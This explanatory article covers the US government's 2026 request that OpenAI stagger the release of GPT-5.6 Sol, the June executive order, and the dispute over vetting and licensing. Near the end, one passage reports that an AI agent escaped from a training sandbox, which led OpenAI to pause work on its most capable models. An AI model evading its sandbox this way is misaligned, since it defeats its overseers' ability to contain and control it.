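# OpenAI's objection to US government vetting of the GPT-5.6 Sol release

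## How the release of GPT-5.6 Sol came to be restricted

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol, a large language model, on 26 June 2026 for only about 20 organisations, because the US government had asked it to keep the first release small. It opened the model to the public on 9 July. In its launch announcement, OpenAI objected to the arrangement, saying it did not want this kind of government access process to become the long-term default. It did not object to government testing itself. Much of the argument since then has been about who decided what and when, and about the wording of an executive order that President Donald Trump had signed on 2 June.

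Sol is the flagship of a family of three models. OpenAI explained their names in its 26 June announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). The number marks the generation, while Sol, Terra and Luna mark tiers of capability that OpenAI can update separately. At its launch Sol was a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability then available. Terra performs about as well as the older GPT-5.5 at half the cost, and Luna is fast and cheap. The government's request held back all three models.

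Officials worried mainly about cybersecurity, because a model that can find flaws in software helps both the people who patch them and the people who exploit them. In April OpenAI's rival Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos, a model that appeared to be very good at finding such flaws. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about it, as Binkley and O'Brien reported in *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026). Some of Trump's allies then began to look for better ways of getting such models to trusted security experts. This was a reversal for the administration, which on its first day had rescinded a Biden-era requirement that AI companies submit safety tests to the government. Roytburg and Nolan called the reversal striking in *OpenAI agrees to stagger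 rollout of its most powerful model* (2026).

### The June order

The White House first planned to act in May. It invited technology executives to the Oval Office on Thursday 21 May for the signing of an executive order on AI, but Trump called the event off a few hours beforehand, telling reporters that he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that he had spoken with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, his former AI adviser, between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Sacks had seemed willing to let the order through earlier that week. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reported that he later told Trump he feared voluntary vetting would work as a de facto licensing regime. Critics use that phrase for a system in which companies need permission in practice though no law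 requires it. This concern was already being raised a month before anyone outside the government and OpenAI had heard of a restriction on GPT-5.6.

Trump signed a revised version on 2 June, without a ceremony. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two texts and found only two notable differences. The maximum period for the government's early look at a model fell from 90 days to 30 (some in the industry had wanted 14), and the Secretary of Commerce joined the list of officials to consult. A source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credited Sacks with the shorter period and with keeping the scheme voluntary while others pushed to make it mandatory. The text of the May draft had already made the scheme voluntary, and Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, found the same disclaimer of licensing in both versions, though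 Sacks may well have prevented a mandatory version during the negotiations.

The signed text is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or the June order. Most of it is about defending government networks, hospitals, banks and utilities against AI-assisted attacks. In section 3, the part that matters for GPT-5.6, Trump gave a group of agencies 60 days to build two things.

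One is a classified benchmark of how capable a model is at cyber operations. A model that passes its threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", a determination made by the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals intelligence agency, after consulting other officials. Because the benchmark is classified, a company cannot look up the threshold and measure its own model against it, though the agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

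The other is a voluntary framework for dealing with developers. It would let a developer ask the government whether a model in development counts as covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* puts the 60-day deadline at 1 August 2026. OpenAI released Sol to its first customers on day 24 of the 60 and to everyone on day 37, so the whole episode took place while the agencies were still supposed to be writing the rules for it.

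Section 3(b)(ii) of the order Trump signed provides for government access to a model for "up to 30 days" before the date when developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Morrison Foerster and BGR both read it that way. Some news reports describe the period differently. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, wrote that the government could vet a model for up to a month before its public release, which does not match the order's text. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, and Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* give the same impression. The May draft also counted back from release to partners but allowed 90 days, which is why The Washington Times (2026) described that period as coming ahead of release to partners, "let alone the general public".

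Under the order's text, the government sees the model for up to 30 days, then selected partners get it, and the public gets it at some later date. The common reading leaves out the partner stage and assumes that a company can launch as soon as the government's review period ends. The order sets no time limit for the partner stage, and its framework provisions do not mention public release. The design therefore always allowed for a period in which a small group, chosen with officials' help, has the model and the public does not. The White House fact sheet released the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also fits this reading. It omits the 30 days and describes the framework in terms of early access for trusted partners who would strengthen cybersecurity.

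Officials cite section 3(c) of the order when someone accuses them of licensing AI. Under this clause, nothing in section 3 "shall be construed to authorize" a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause is narrower than a ban on licensing, though people often describe it as one. It prevents an agency from using section 3 as its authority for a licence requirement, but the agency keeps any powers it has under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Section 5 also rules out any right that a company could enforce in court based on the order. Because 3(c) covers only mandatory requirements, it does not apply to a request that a company feels unable to refuse.

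### Which offices took part

The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, formally hold the leading roles, but other offices were more visible in the GPT-5.6 case. Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* that the request to OpenAI came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates federal cybersecurity policy, and its Office of Science and Technology Policy. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Bessent each dealt in person with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

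The testing fell to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology and is unrelated to CISA. CAISI had been testing frontier models long before the June order, under voluntary agreements with the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide a version with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers can measure capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide.

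The June order does not mention CAISI, and it mentions CAISI's parent institute only as the channel through which the other agencies consult the Secretary of Commerce. This leaves it somewhat unclear how the established testing arrangement and the new NSA-led benchmark were meant to fit together, and nobody had settled the question in June 2026.

### From 24 June to 9 July

OpenAI had been talking to the government about GPT-5.6 for about a month before the launch. Altman had meetings at the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company expected that it might have to release the model in stages, but not that the government would approve each customer or that the number of customers would be limited to about 20.

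On Wednesday 24 June, Altman told staff at a question-and-answer session that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners because the federal government had asked for that. He presented compliance as the quickest way to a wide release, according to The Information, which broke the story. Altman discussed the model with Lutnick the same day. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

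Altman followed up with a memo on Thursday 25 June. He wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period" and that he hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later" if all went well. News outlets reported this within hours. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Anthropic had withdrawn two models in June under a Commerce Department order, but it had already released them.

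On Friday 26 June, OpenAI began a limited preview, a first release to a small group of chosen customers. They could use the models through OpenAI's programming interface, its coding tool Codex and, according to Quartz (2026), Amazon's Bedrock platform. OpenAI's public wording was milder than Altman's memo. The company wrote that it was starting with trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". In a briefing that day, which WIRED covered in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, executives said that OpenAI had sent the government a list of names and received feedback on it. They said they could not share how the White House was deciding, and pointed out that the voluntary framework of the June order did not exist yet. OpenAI planned to add more customers the following week, including some abroad.

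Over the next eleven days CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Altman later described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick, Bessent and other officials, during which OpenAI made "many changes". Smillie's *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (2026) notes that he did not say what they were. Without knowing what OpenAI changed, or whether it would have made the same changes anyway, outsiders cannot tell how much the government's involvement affected the released model.

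Late on Tuesday 7 July, OpenAI announced on X that the general release would come on Thursday and that it was immediately expanding the preview worldwide. A source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light, and OpenAI used similar language. A White House official rejected that description. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in a statement in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing the June order as proof that Washington does not license AI models. By the official's account, any tests or meetings were voluntary.

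The general release followed on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced all three models for ChatGPT, Codex and the API, with full availability over the next 24 hours. Paying ChatGPT users got Sol, while free users got Terra in Codex and in a new tool for office work.

The government had some knowledge of the model for about a month before a group of trusted partners got it, and the public got it after them. This is roughly the sequence in section 3(b) of the June order, though the framework did not exist yet. The resemblance has limits. OpenAI wrote that it had "previewed our plans and the models' capabilities" for officials in that first month, which could mean anything from a slide presentation to full access for testers. As far as anyone has disclosed, GPT-5.6 had also not been designated a covered frontier model under the NSA's benchmark. And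 under the order the developer and the government choose partners together, while Altman's memo described the government approving them.

### Five things that people call vetting

Writers on the GPT-5.6 affair have used "vetting" to mean at least five different things. A person can consistently favour one and oppose another, and much of the confusion about OpenAI's position comes from treating them as the same.

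In pre-release testing, government experts examine a model before the public can use it, as they do under CAISI's agreements. The testers measure the model's capabilities, report what they find and may suggest fixes. Testing does not have to include the power to block a release, and companies take part in the CAISI agreements voluntarily. It can still delay a launch if the company chooses to wait for the results, or thinks it had better.

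Advance notice requires less of a company. The developer tells officials what it is about to release, when, and roughly what the model can do. It does not have to hand anything over, and officials do not have to act on the information. OpenAI gave this kind of notice in the weeks before 26 June.

A company can stagger a release, giving some customers the model before others, without any government involvement. Anthropic chose to do this in April, when it gave Mythos to selected partners and kept it from the public. OpenAI also had its own reason for going in stages. In its 26 June announcement, it wrote that benchmarks cannot capture every way in which people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and it gave that uncertainty as a reason for a "phased release". Some of the delay might therefore have happened without the government, but public sources don't show how much.

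The GPT-5.6 preview was set apart by customer-by-customer approval, which gave the government a say over which organisations could use the model. OpenAI's descriptions of this arrangement vary in strength. "Shared with the government" suggests notice, "feedback" suggests consultation, and "approving access customer by customer" suggests a veto. The last phrase, Altman's, is probably the most accurate, because he was explaining the arrangement to his own employees and had less reason to soften it. Roytburg and Nolan also understood from the company that customers needed government clearance before getting access. Outsiders have had to judge the process without published criteria.

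Licensing is a legal requirement that a company get the government's permission before releasing a model. It applies to the model, not to a list of customers. The United States had no such requirement in June 2026. Critics who spoke of de facto licensing accepted this, but argued that the requests had much the same effect. The White House official who denied giving a green light went further than denying licensing, and said that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". Scope presumably includes which customers get a model. If so, the official's statement is very hard to reconcile with the memo that Altman sent to his staff on 25 June.

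## What OpenAI objected to and what it accepted

OpenAI wanted the government to test powerful models before release, and eventually wanted a law requiring such tests, but it objected to officials choosing its customers or deciding whether a model could be released. It stated this objection in one paragraph of its 26 June launch announcement, and Altman added to it in a memo to staff and a post on X. Three weeks before the announcement, the company had published a long proposal on how the government should review AI models.

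### The 26 June announcement

OpenAI attributed the restriction to the government, writing that it was starting with a small group of partners "at their request", but it did not claim to have been ordered to. Roytburg and Nolan noted that the company described its situation as voluntary, whereas Anthropic had pulled two models under a legal order. So OpenAI publicly objected to the arrangement as policy but did not question its legality.

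OpenAI heavily qualified its objection, writing that "this kind of government access process" should not become "the long-term default". "This kind of" refers to the limited preview for partners whose names the government had seen. By writing "long-term", OpenAI conceded that the process might be acceptable for a while, and "default" allows for exceptions. Someone could agree with this and still want the government to hold back an occasional model that was unusually dangerous.

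OpenAI objected that the process "keeps the best tools from" people who need them, and its list included cyber defenders, businesses and global partners as well as ordinary users and developers. The argument is strongest for cyber defenders. Someone who protects a hospital's network has to find its flaws before an attacker does, and OpenAI wrote that Sol was better at helping people find and fix vulnerabilities than at reliably carrying out complete attacks. If that is right, holding the model back hurts defenders more than it hurts attackers. The argument assumes that defenders outside the preview had no comparable tool, which OpenAI did not try to show. The complaint about global partners also had a concrete basis, because the administration excluded a handful of foreign organisations that OpenAI had asked to include, according to a White House official cited in The Washington Post's *OpenAI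 says the U.S. government will vet users*.

OpenAI gave a tactical reason for complying, without endorsing the process, when it called compliance "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". The general release followed thirteen days later, though nobody can know whether a refusal would have taken longer. OpenAI also had money at stake. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026) pointed out that federal requirements could hurt the industry's profits if they slowed new models, and that OpenAI was preparing to file for a stock market listing. A company in that position has reason to dislike a delay even when the delay is good policy, and to avoid a fight with the administration. These incentives don't refute the point about defenders, but they mean that OpenAI's word isn't enough to establish how much harm the restriction did.

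OpenAI also said that it was working with the administration on the June order's framework and on "a repeatable process for future model releases". On 15 July, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called it understandable that the government was testing models before its framework was complete (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). He expected the framework to set standards, timelines and processes, and argued that neither an "undefined federal process" nor a patchwork of state laws would produce a coherent safety regime.

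The demand for a repeatable process was an objection to improvisation, and it did not rule out officials choosing customers, since they could do that repeatably with published criteria and a deadline. Lehane's list of the people who needed the tools was also shorter than the one in June. It included government, defenders of critical infrastructure, allies and other trusted partners, but no longer ordinary users and developers. The models were on general release by then, so he may have had less reason to mention them.

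### Altman's memo and posts

In his 25 June memo, Altman told staff that OpenAI had made its view clear to the government. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* quotes him as writing that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model" and that the company would work with officials and others in the industry on "a more sustainable approach for future releases". OpenAI said nearly the same thing publicly a day later, which is some evidence that it meant what it published, though Altman may well have expected the memo to leak.

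Altman was blunter on X on launch day, writing that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers" and was confident that "we will get to a better place". The Washington Post wrote that he did not welcome the additional federal oversight, which is broader than the words it quoted. *The U.S. Government Now Controls Who Gets GPT-5.6 Access*, a post on SmarterX's company blog, gives a fuller version of his remarks. In it, Altman also says that a preview period for extended red teaming, in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses, "is not a bad idea". SmarterX's paraphrase describes the preview period as *required*. If that is accurate, Altman could accept a compulsory delay before public release but objected to officials choosing who got the model during it.

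Altman also wrote in the post that Sol was launching in limited preview "instead of the open access launch we were planning on". This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's announcement the same day, which presented a phased release as partly the company's own idea. Altman may have meant the plan before the talks with the government, since OpenAI had known for some weeks that it might have to release the model in stages. But the plainest reading is that OpenAI would have opened Sol to everyone on 26 June if the government had not asked it to wait, and that its own caution explains little of the delay.

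In a CNBC interview on 9 July, which Smillie reported, Altman approved of the government testing new models for problems if the process was "understandable, fair and quick". He thought the government shared those goals and guessed that the process would go much more smoothly for OpenAI's next model. He did not say that testing had to be voluntary, which is less surprising given what OpenAI had proposed in June.

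### The June blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a policy blueprint, gives the fullest account of what the company wanted. It is dated 2 June, the day Trump signed the June order. OpenAI was already talking to officials about GPT-5.6 by then but did not yet know that they would approve customers one at a time, so the blueprint shows what the company thought about government review before it had that grievance.

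OpenAI wanted CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, to become the government's main institution for frontier AI safety. It asked for a permanent CAISI with statutory powers, proper funding, and a director who reports to the Commerce Secretary or another Cabinet-level official. It also wanted CAISI to be able to hire technical staff quickly at competitive pay and run tests on classified computers. Other agencies would share staff and data with CAISI on cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear threats.

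Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, the law would require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. The testers would look at what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains in the system as deployed. They could recommend fixes, but it would not be their job "to approve or block deployments". The developer would still decide whether to release the model, but would have to publish the findings and explain its response.

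The law would also set a deadline for CAISI's review. If CAISI missed it because it was short of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Updated versions of a model would need a new evaluation only if they passed certain thresholds. Developers could share a model with outside testers and researchers before or during the review.

OpenAI wanted more compulsory testing than the White House, whose June order made participation voluntary. It also preferred to have civilian scientists at CAISI in charge, while the order relied on the NSA to evaluate risks, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). OpenAI still welcomed the order. Altman posted that it "gets the balance right", according to UPI's *OpenAI CEO Altman to meet with politicians, officials in D.C*, and OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), the short post that introduced the proposal,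 called it "another important step forward".

OpenAI's offer of compulsory testing is weaker than it looks. Testing would begin only when CAISI was ready, and OpenAI gave neither a date nor a way of deciding when that was. It also didn't say how long CAISI would have to test a model. Because the developer could release the model if CAISI missed the deadline, the requirement would work only if CAISI had enough money and staff to finish in time.

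That week Altman went to Washington to ask Congress for more money for testing at the Commerce Department and for more government scientists with expertise in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security, Reuters reported. On the same trip he argued against proposals to require developers to get government approval before a release. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* described this as a pitch for the capacity to evaluate models "rather than authority to block them".

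If the blueprint had been law in June and CAISI had been fully staffed, CAISI would have had the right to test Sol before its release, and OpenAI would have had the right to release it once the tests were over, whatever they found. Officials who wanted to limit the model to 20 customers would have needed to persuade the company. The limits OpenAI proposed on CAISI's formal powers would not have prevented an informal request like the one the company received.

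### Where OpenAI stood on each kind of vetting

OpenAI had accepted government testing in practice for almost two years and wanted Congress to require it. People sometimes say the company wanted no government vetting, but that is roughly true only of approval, both of customers and of models. Here is how OpenAI's statements from June and July 2026 apply to the five things that people call vetting.

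| Kind of vetting | OpenAI's position | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | Accepted; proposed a legal requirement for the most capable models | How long tests may take, and when CAISI would be ready |
| Advance notice | Accepted in practice; it told officials about GPT-5.6 before the launch | Whether the law should require notice for models that need no test |
| Staggered release | Accepted; Altman thought a preview period for red teaming reasonable | How long a preview should last, and who decides that a model needs one |
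| Customer-by-customer approval | Complied for GPT-5.6; rejected as a long-term default | Whether it would be acceptable in an emergency or under published criteria |
| Licensing | Rejected | What the government could do if a developer ignored a grave warning from testers |

The last gap is the most serious. Under the blueprint, a developer that released a model against CAISI's advice would face bad publicity and possibly legal liability if severe harm followed, both of which would come after the release. OpenAI also called for "enforceable consequences" for companies that fail to meet transparency, reporting and safety obligations, but it did not explain how these would apply to a company that published the warning, responded to it and released the model anyway.

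OpenAI wrote in the blueprint that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, "must ultimately determine the rules", and that no single lab should decide the pace of AI innovation. But it also wrote that "developers should remain responsible for deployment decisions". These positions are compatible if legislators write general rules and companies apply them to particular models, as in much of business regulation. It is harder to see how a government could control the pace of innovation without the power to hold back any model. OpenAI's answer was that CAISI would supply the information and policymakers could decide on further measures later.

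### Licensing, Mythos and the June order

In May 2023 Altman proposed to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. Three years later he reversed his position and asked Congress not to require approval. The Next Web called his 2026 position consistent with OpenAI's earlier one, which is true only if his 2023 testimony is left out.

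Altman dropped his support for licensing well before GPT-5.6, so he did not do so because officials had held up one of his products. By May 2025, when he next testified in Congress, he was stressing that ill-considered rules must not slow American AI down (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*). In June 2026 OpenAI opposed both licensing by an agency with published standards and case-by-case approval by the White House, so it can't defend the change by saying that it objects only to the second. In its blueprint, OpenAI argued against a government veto without mentioning that Altman had once proposed one.

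Altman's treatment of Anthropic is a second weakness. When Anthropic limited Mythos to selected partners in April 2026, he called it "fear-based marketing". On 30 April OpenAI announced that it would offer its own security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, only to "critical cyber defenders", who had to submit their credentials and explain how they planned to use it. AI Law Wiki's *News-OpenAI-Cyber-Restrictions-2026* (2026) remarked on the similarity. Altman could reply that he was mocking the way Anthropic talked about Mythos, and some security researchers agreed that the company had overstated the model's abilities. Still, he had criticised a rival for restricting access, and within weeks OpenAI restricted access in much the same way.

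That episode weakens Altman's complaint about Anthropic more than his complaint about the government, because in both April cases the company chose who got the model. OpenAI has never argued that everyone should get every model at once. Defenders could apply for GPT-5.5-Cyber on OpenAI's website, whereas The Washington Post reported that individual users had no way to seek access to Sol.

But in his 30 April post, which LatestLY's *GPT-5.5-Cyber Announced* (2026) reproduced, Altman had written that OpenAI would work with the government and the rest of the field to "figure out trusted access for cyber". Helping to design an access scheme is a smaller role than approving names on a list, but an official who had read that post could still have been surprised by the complaint two months later.

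OpenAI had earlier endorsed the outline of the arrangement it criticised on 26 June. Section 3 of the June order included a partner stage that gave the government a part in choosing early customers. Altman praised the order on the day Trump signed it, and UPI, citing The Hill, reported that OpenAI was among the companies that had worked on it with the White House.

OpenAI can still reasonably object that customer-by-customer approval was a worse arrangement than the one it praised in the order, which provided for a joint choice of partners and only for covered models. But it can't claim to have been surprised that the government had a role in choosing early customers, and its announcement would have been clearer if it had specified how much of a role it could accept.

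### From compulsory rules to limits on capability

By September OpenAI was asking for more regulation than it had in June. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called on Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned. He wanted the rules to depend on what models can do and to apply to the handful of labs building the most capable systems, and he pointed to the June blueprint as the basis. He also announced OpenAI's support for four California bills, and wrote that the company had declined to endorse some of them before but had reconsidered after the recent jump in capabilities. OpenAI had given no such explanation in the blueprint for its change of mind on licensing.

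Lehane's September essay went beyond the blueprint's approach to testing by saying that governments should establish shared "safety bars" for when and how AI development should slow or stop. OpenAI had expressed similar ideas before. In June, Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed an international organisation that could coordinate the leading AI efforts, "including slowing frontier development when needed", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. OpenAI's *Our principles* had also said that the company expected to need to work with governments at times to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". These statements make it still harder to describe OpenAI as opposed to all outside restraint.

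On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI labs agree to limit how far superintelligence (AI more capable than people) may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the labs would measure their models on a common scale with a series of thresholds. Before moving past a threshold, a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew.

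OpenAI favours perplexity as the scale. Perplexity scores how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI called it its "closest approximation of model IQ". Pachocki had suggested this measure a week earlier, in a proposal covered in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Altman and Brockman said the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but did not say where it should be.

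They argued that the rules have to be shared because a cautious lab would otherwise fall behind. Their example was OpenAI's pause in September, when it stopped training and testing its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the agent. They wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

OpenAI's objection to the two-week restriction in June is mostly consistent with its call in November for limits on the whole industry. The June arrangement determined who could use a finished model, while the November limits would determine how capable a model a lab may build. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, had argued in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* that the June restriction slowed releases but not development inside the labs. Someone worried about losing control of advanced AI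 could reasonably think the government had restricted the wrong thing. Shared thresholds would also bind OpenAI's competitors, whereas the June request applied to OpenAI alone.

The harder problem is who would enforce the limits. If a lab must show adequate safeguards before it goes further, someone has to review them and be able to refuse. Constantin noted that Altman and Brockman did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. If a government body checked compliance and could stop a lab, the scheme would be close to the licensing that Altman had lobbied against in June. If the labs judged one another, private companies would be setting the pace of AI, and OpenAI had written in its blueprint that democratic governments should make that decision.

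## The administration's case for a staggered release

Officials argued that a model as good at finding software flaws as GPT-5.6 should reach defenders before everyone else. They also insisted that nobody had forced OpenAI to hold it back. In June, mostly unnamed sources gave the security reasons. Named officials have made much the same argument, but about powerful models in general.

### Defenders first

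A source familiar with the matter told Axios that the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, not because it had decided to be stricter with AI companies. The source said the administration wanted to ensure companies had adequate safeguards for models that powerful. An unnamed source told CNN, in a story that Hiru News republished, that OpenAI and the administration both considered the model "on par" with Mythos. If so, OpenAI agreed with the government about the model's capability but still objected to the restriction.

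If a model finds an unknown flaw in software that hospitals use, an attacker may be able to exploit it the same day. But the software's maker has to write and test a patch, and then each hospital has to install it, which can take weeks. A release to everyone at once therefore favours attackers for a while, even if most users are defenders. If the software's maker gets the model first, it can fix some flaws before criminals or foreign spies get it too. The delay also gives government testers time to look for ways around the model's safeguards. Withdrawing an unsafe model after release wouldn't undo break-ins that had already happened.

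Giving defenders a lead over attackers is also the government's best answer to OpenAI's complaint that the restriction kept the model from cyber defenders. An open launch would have given defenders the model sooner, but attackers would have had it at the same time.

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, whose office was one of the two that asked OpenAI to limit the release, has made the argument publicly. He told a conference in September that the United States and its allies were "buying time for our systems to become more secure", according to CyberScoop's *Governments 'buying time' in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*. He added that AI had exposed old security problems, which organisations had neglected for decades, more than it had created new ones. That supports a temporary delay, because defenders could fix some existing flaws before attackers use them.

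The June order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse to find and confirm software flaws and coordinate the patches, according to the text published by the White House. OpenAI launched Sol on 26 June, six days before the 2 July deadline, so an open launch could have given everyone access to the model before the clearinghouse was running.

The argument supports a head start for defenders better than it supports a list of about 20 customers. Cairncross said in August that the administration wanted defenders to have the technology "as quickly and at scale as possible", according to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026). Twenty organisations is few by that standard, though a few of them could protect a great many people if they make widely used software.

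The administration had also been inconsistent about which models needed this treatment. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, wrote that the White House had reportedly stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies. It had not applied the same scrutiny to OpenAI's trusted-access programme for GPT-5.5, although tests by OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute put that model close to Mythos. The administration could reply that it was still working out its policy in the spring, and that treating GPT-5.6 like Mythos was a step towards consistency.

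### Lutnick's concern and the missing framework

The report that Commerce Secretary Lutnick wanted every relevant agency to test and approve GPT-5.6 comes from Axios' unnamed source, not from Lutnick.

There was a sensible reason to involve more than one agency. Kahn pointed out that CAISI, the testing body in Lutnick's department, may not have access to the classified information that would help it judge a model's risks. It also may not have the expertise in advanced cyber operations that parts of the national security establishment have. Even a competent CAISI test could therefore miss something the NSA would recognise.

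The agencies had also been fighting over who should do the testing. According to a Washington Post story that Kahn cited, the Commerce Department wanted to keep leading it, and the intelligence agencies wanted responsibility too. The NSA-led procedure in the June order might have settled this, but it did not exist yet. Lutnick therefore had no rule for deciding whose tests were enough, and asking for everyone's was the cautious choice.

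The lack of a procedure for delaying a release is also part of the case for improvising one. When OpenAI was ready to launch, officials could either allow the immediate public release of a model they considered as capable as Mythos or ask for a short delay. Someone who takes the security argument seriously would probably choose the delay.

The administration can fairly be blamed for having no framework. Axios reported that infighting had held up the order for weeks, but the cancelled signing on 21 May made little difference to GPT-5.6. The May draft was nearly the same as the June text and presumably had the same 60-day deadline, which would have fallen on 20 July. The earlier delay matters more. The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump's Sudden U-Turn* quoted an official who said that officials had known about Mythos since February, which gave them four months to prepare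 for the next model like it.

### The claim that nothing was compulsory

The administration made its clearest public statement about the affair to Axios on 7 July, when a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions rest with the companies. Axios did not name the official, so no named person is accountable for the words. They still carry more weight than a leak, because the official gave them as a statement in response to a news story.

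The administration's strongest argument is that the government asked and OpenAI agreed. Governments sometimes ask newspapers to hold a story about a military operation, and editors sometimes agree even though no law requires it. The Commerce Department had shown with Anthropic that it could issue a binding order, but Cybersecurity Dive stressed that OpenAI was only complying with a request. How free OpenAI was to refuse is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on what the company thought would happen if it did.

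Officials seem to have called a scheme "voluntary" if no law compelled companies to take part, even when the White House had already secured a promise from every company that mattered. A senior White House official told Politico of the May draft that "it wasn't mandatory, but we did get an agreement from all of them" to abide by it, The Daily Beast reported. An official who uses the word this way could ask OpenAI to limit a release, expect it to agree, and sincerely deny having required anything.

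David Sacks made a similar legal claim under his own name on the day Trump signed the June order. He wrote on X that the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime, so it could not turn into an "FDA for AI", according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). The FDA, or Food and Drug Administration, must approve new medicines before companies can sell them. Sacks overstated the order's licensing clause, which is narrower than a ban.

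### Why the administration needed both claims

Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI when he returned to office, ending its requirement to report safety tests. The June order opened with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". In August, Cairncross told the Black Hat security conference that a regulatory regime would "strangle growth, development, and innovation" and be obsolete within 48 hours of adoption.

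After repealing the reporting duty, the administration relied on companies to show it their models. It could ask for a delay, but it needed a good reason to interfere in a product launch, and the danger of cyberattacks was one that even opponents of regulation might accept. It also needed the delay to be voluntary, because a compulsory one would have amounted to licensing the model and looked like the regulation it had spent 2025 attacking.

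A week before OpenAI's staff learned of the request, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) had already described a "shadow AI policy", in which the White House opposed regulation while intervening company by company without clear rules. The two claims made that policy easier to defend, but they are in tension. Leaving the final decision to OpenAI makes less sense the more dangerous GPT-5.6 was. The July statement implies that the administration would have let OpenAI release Sol to everyone on 26 June, which officials would have found hard to accept if they believed the model was as dangerous as Mythos.

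### The split inside the administration

Different officials had pressed the two claims since at least May. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an order under which AI models would be released only after being "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of balancing innovation and safety but described the government's charge as "maintaining safety". The same day, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles responded that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". Mitchell (2026), in *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux*, took this to mean that an FDA-style regime was unlikely. She also reported, citing unnamed sources, that some officials wanted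 to make pre-release review a condition of government contracts.

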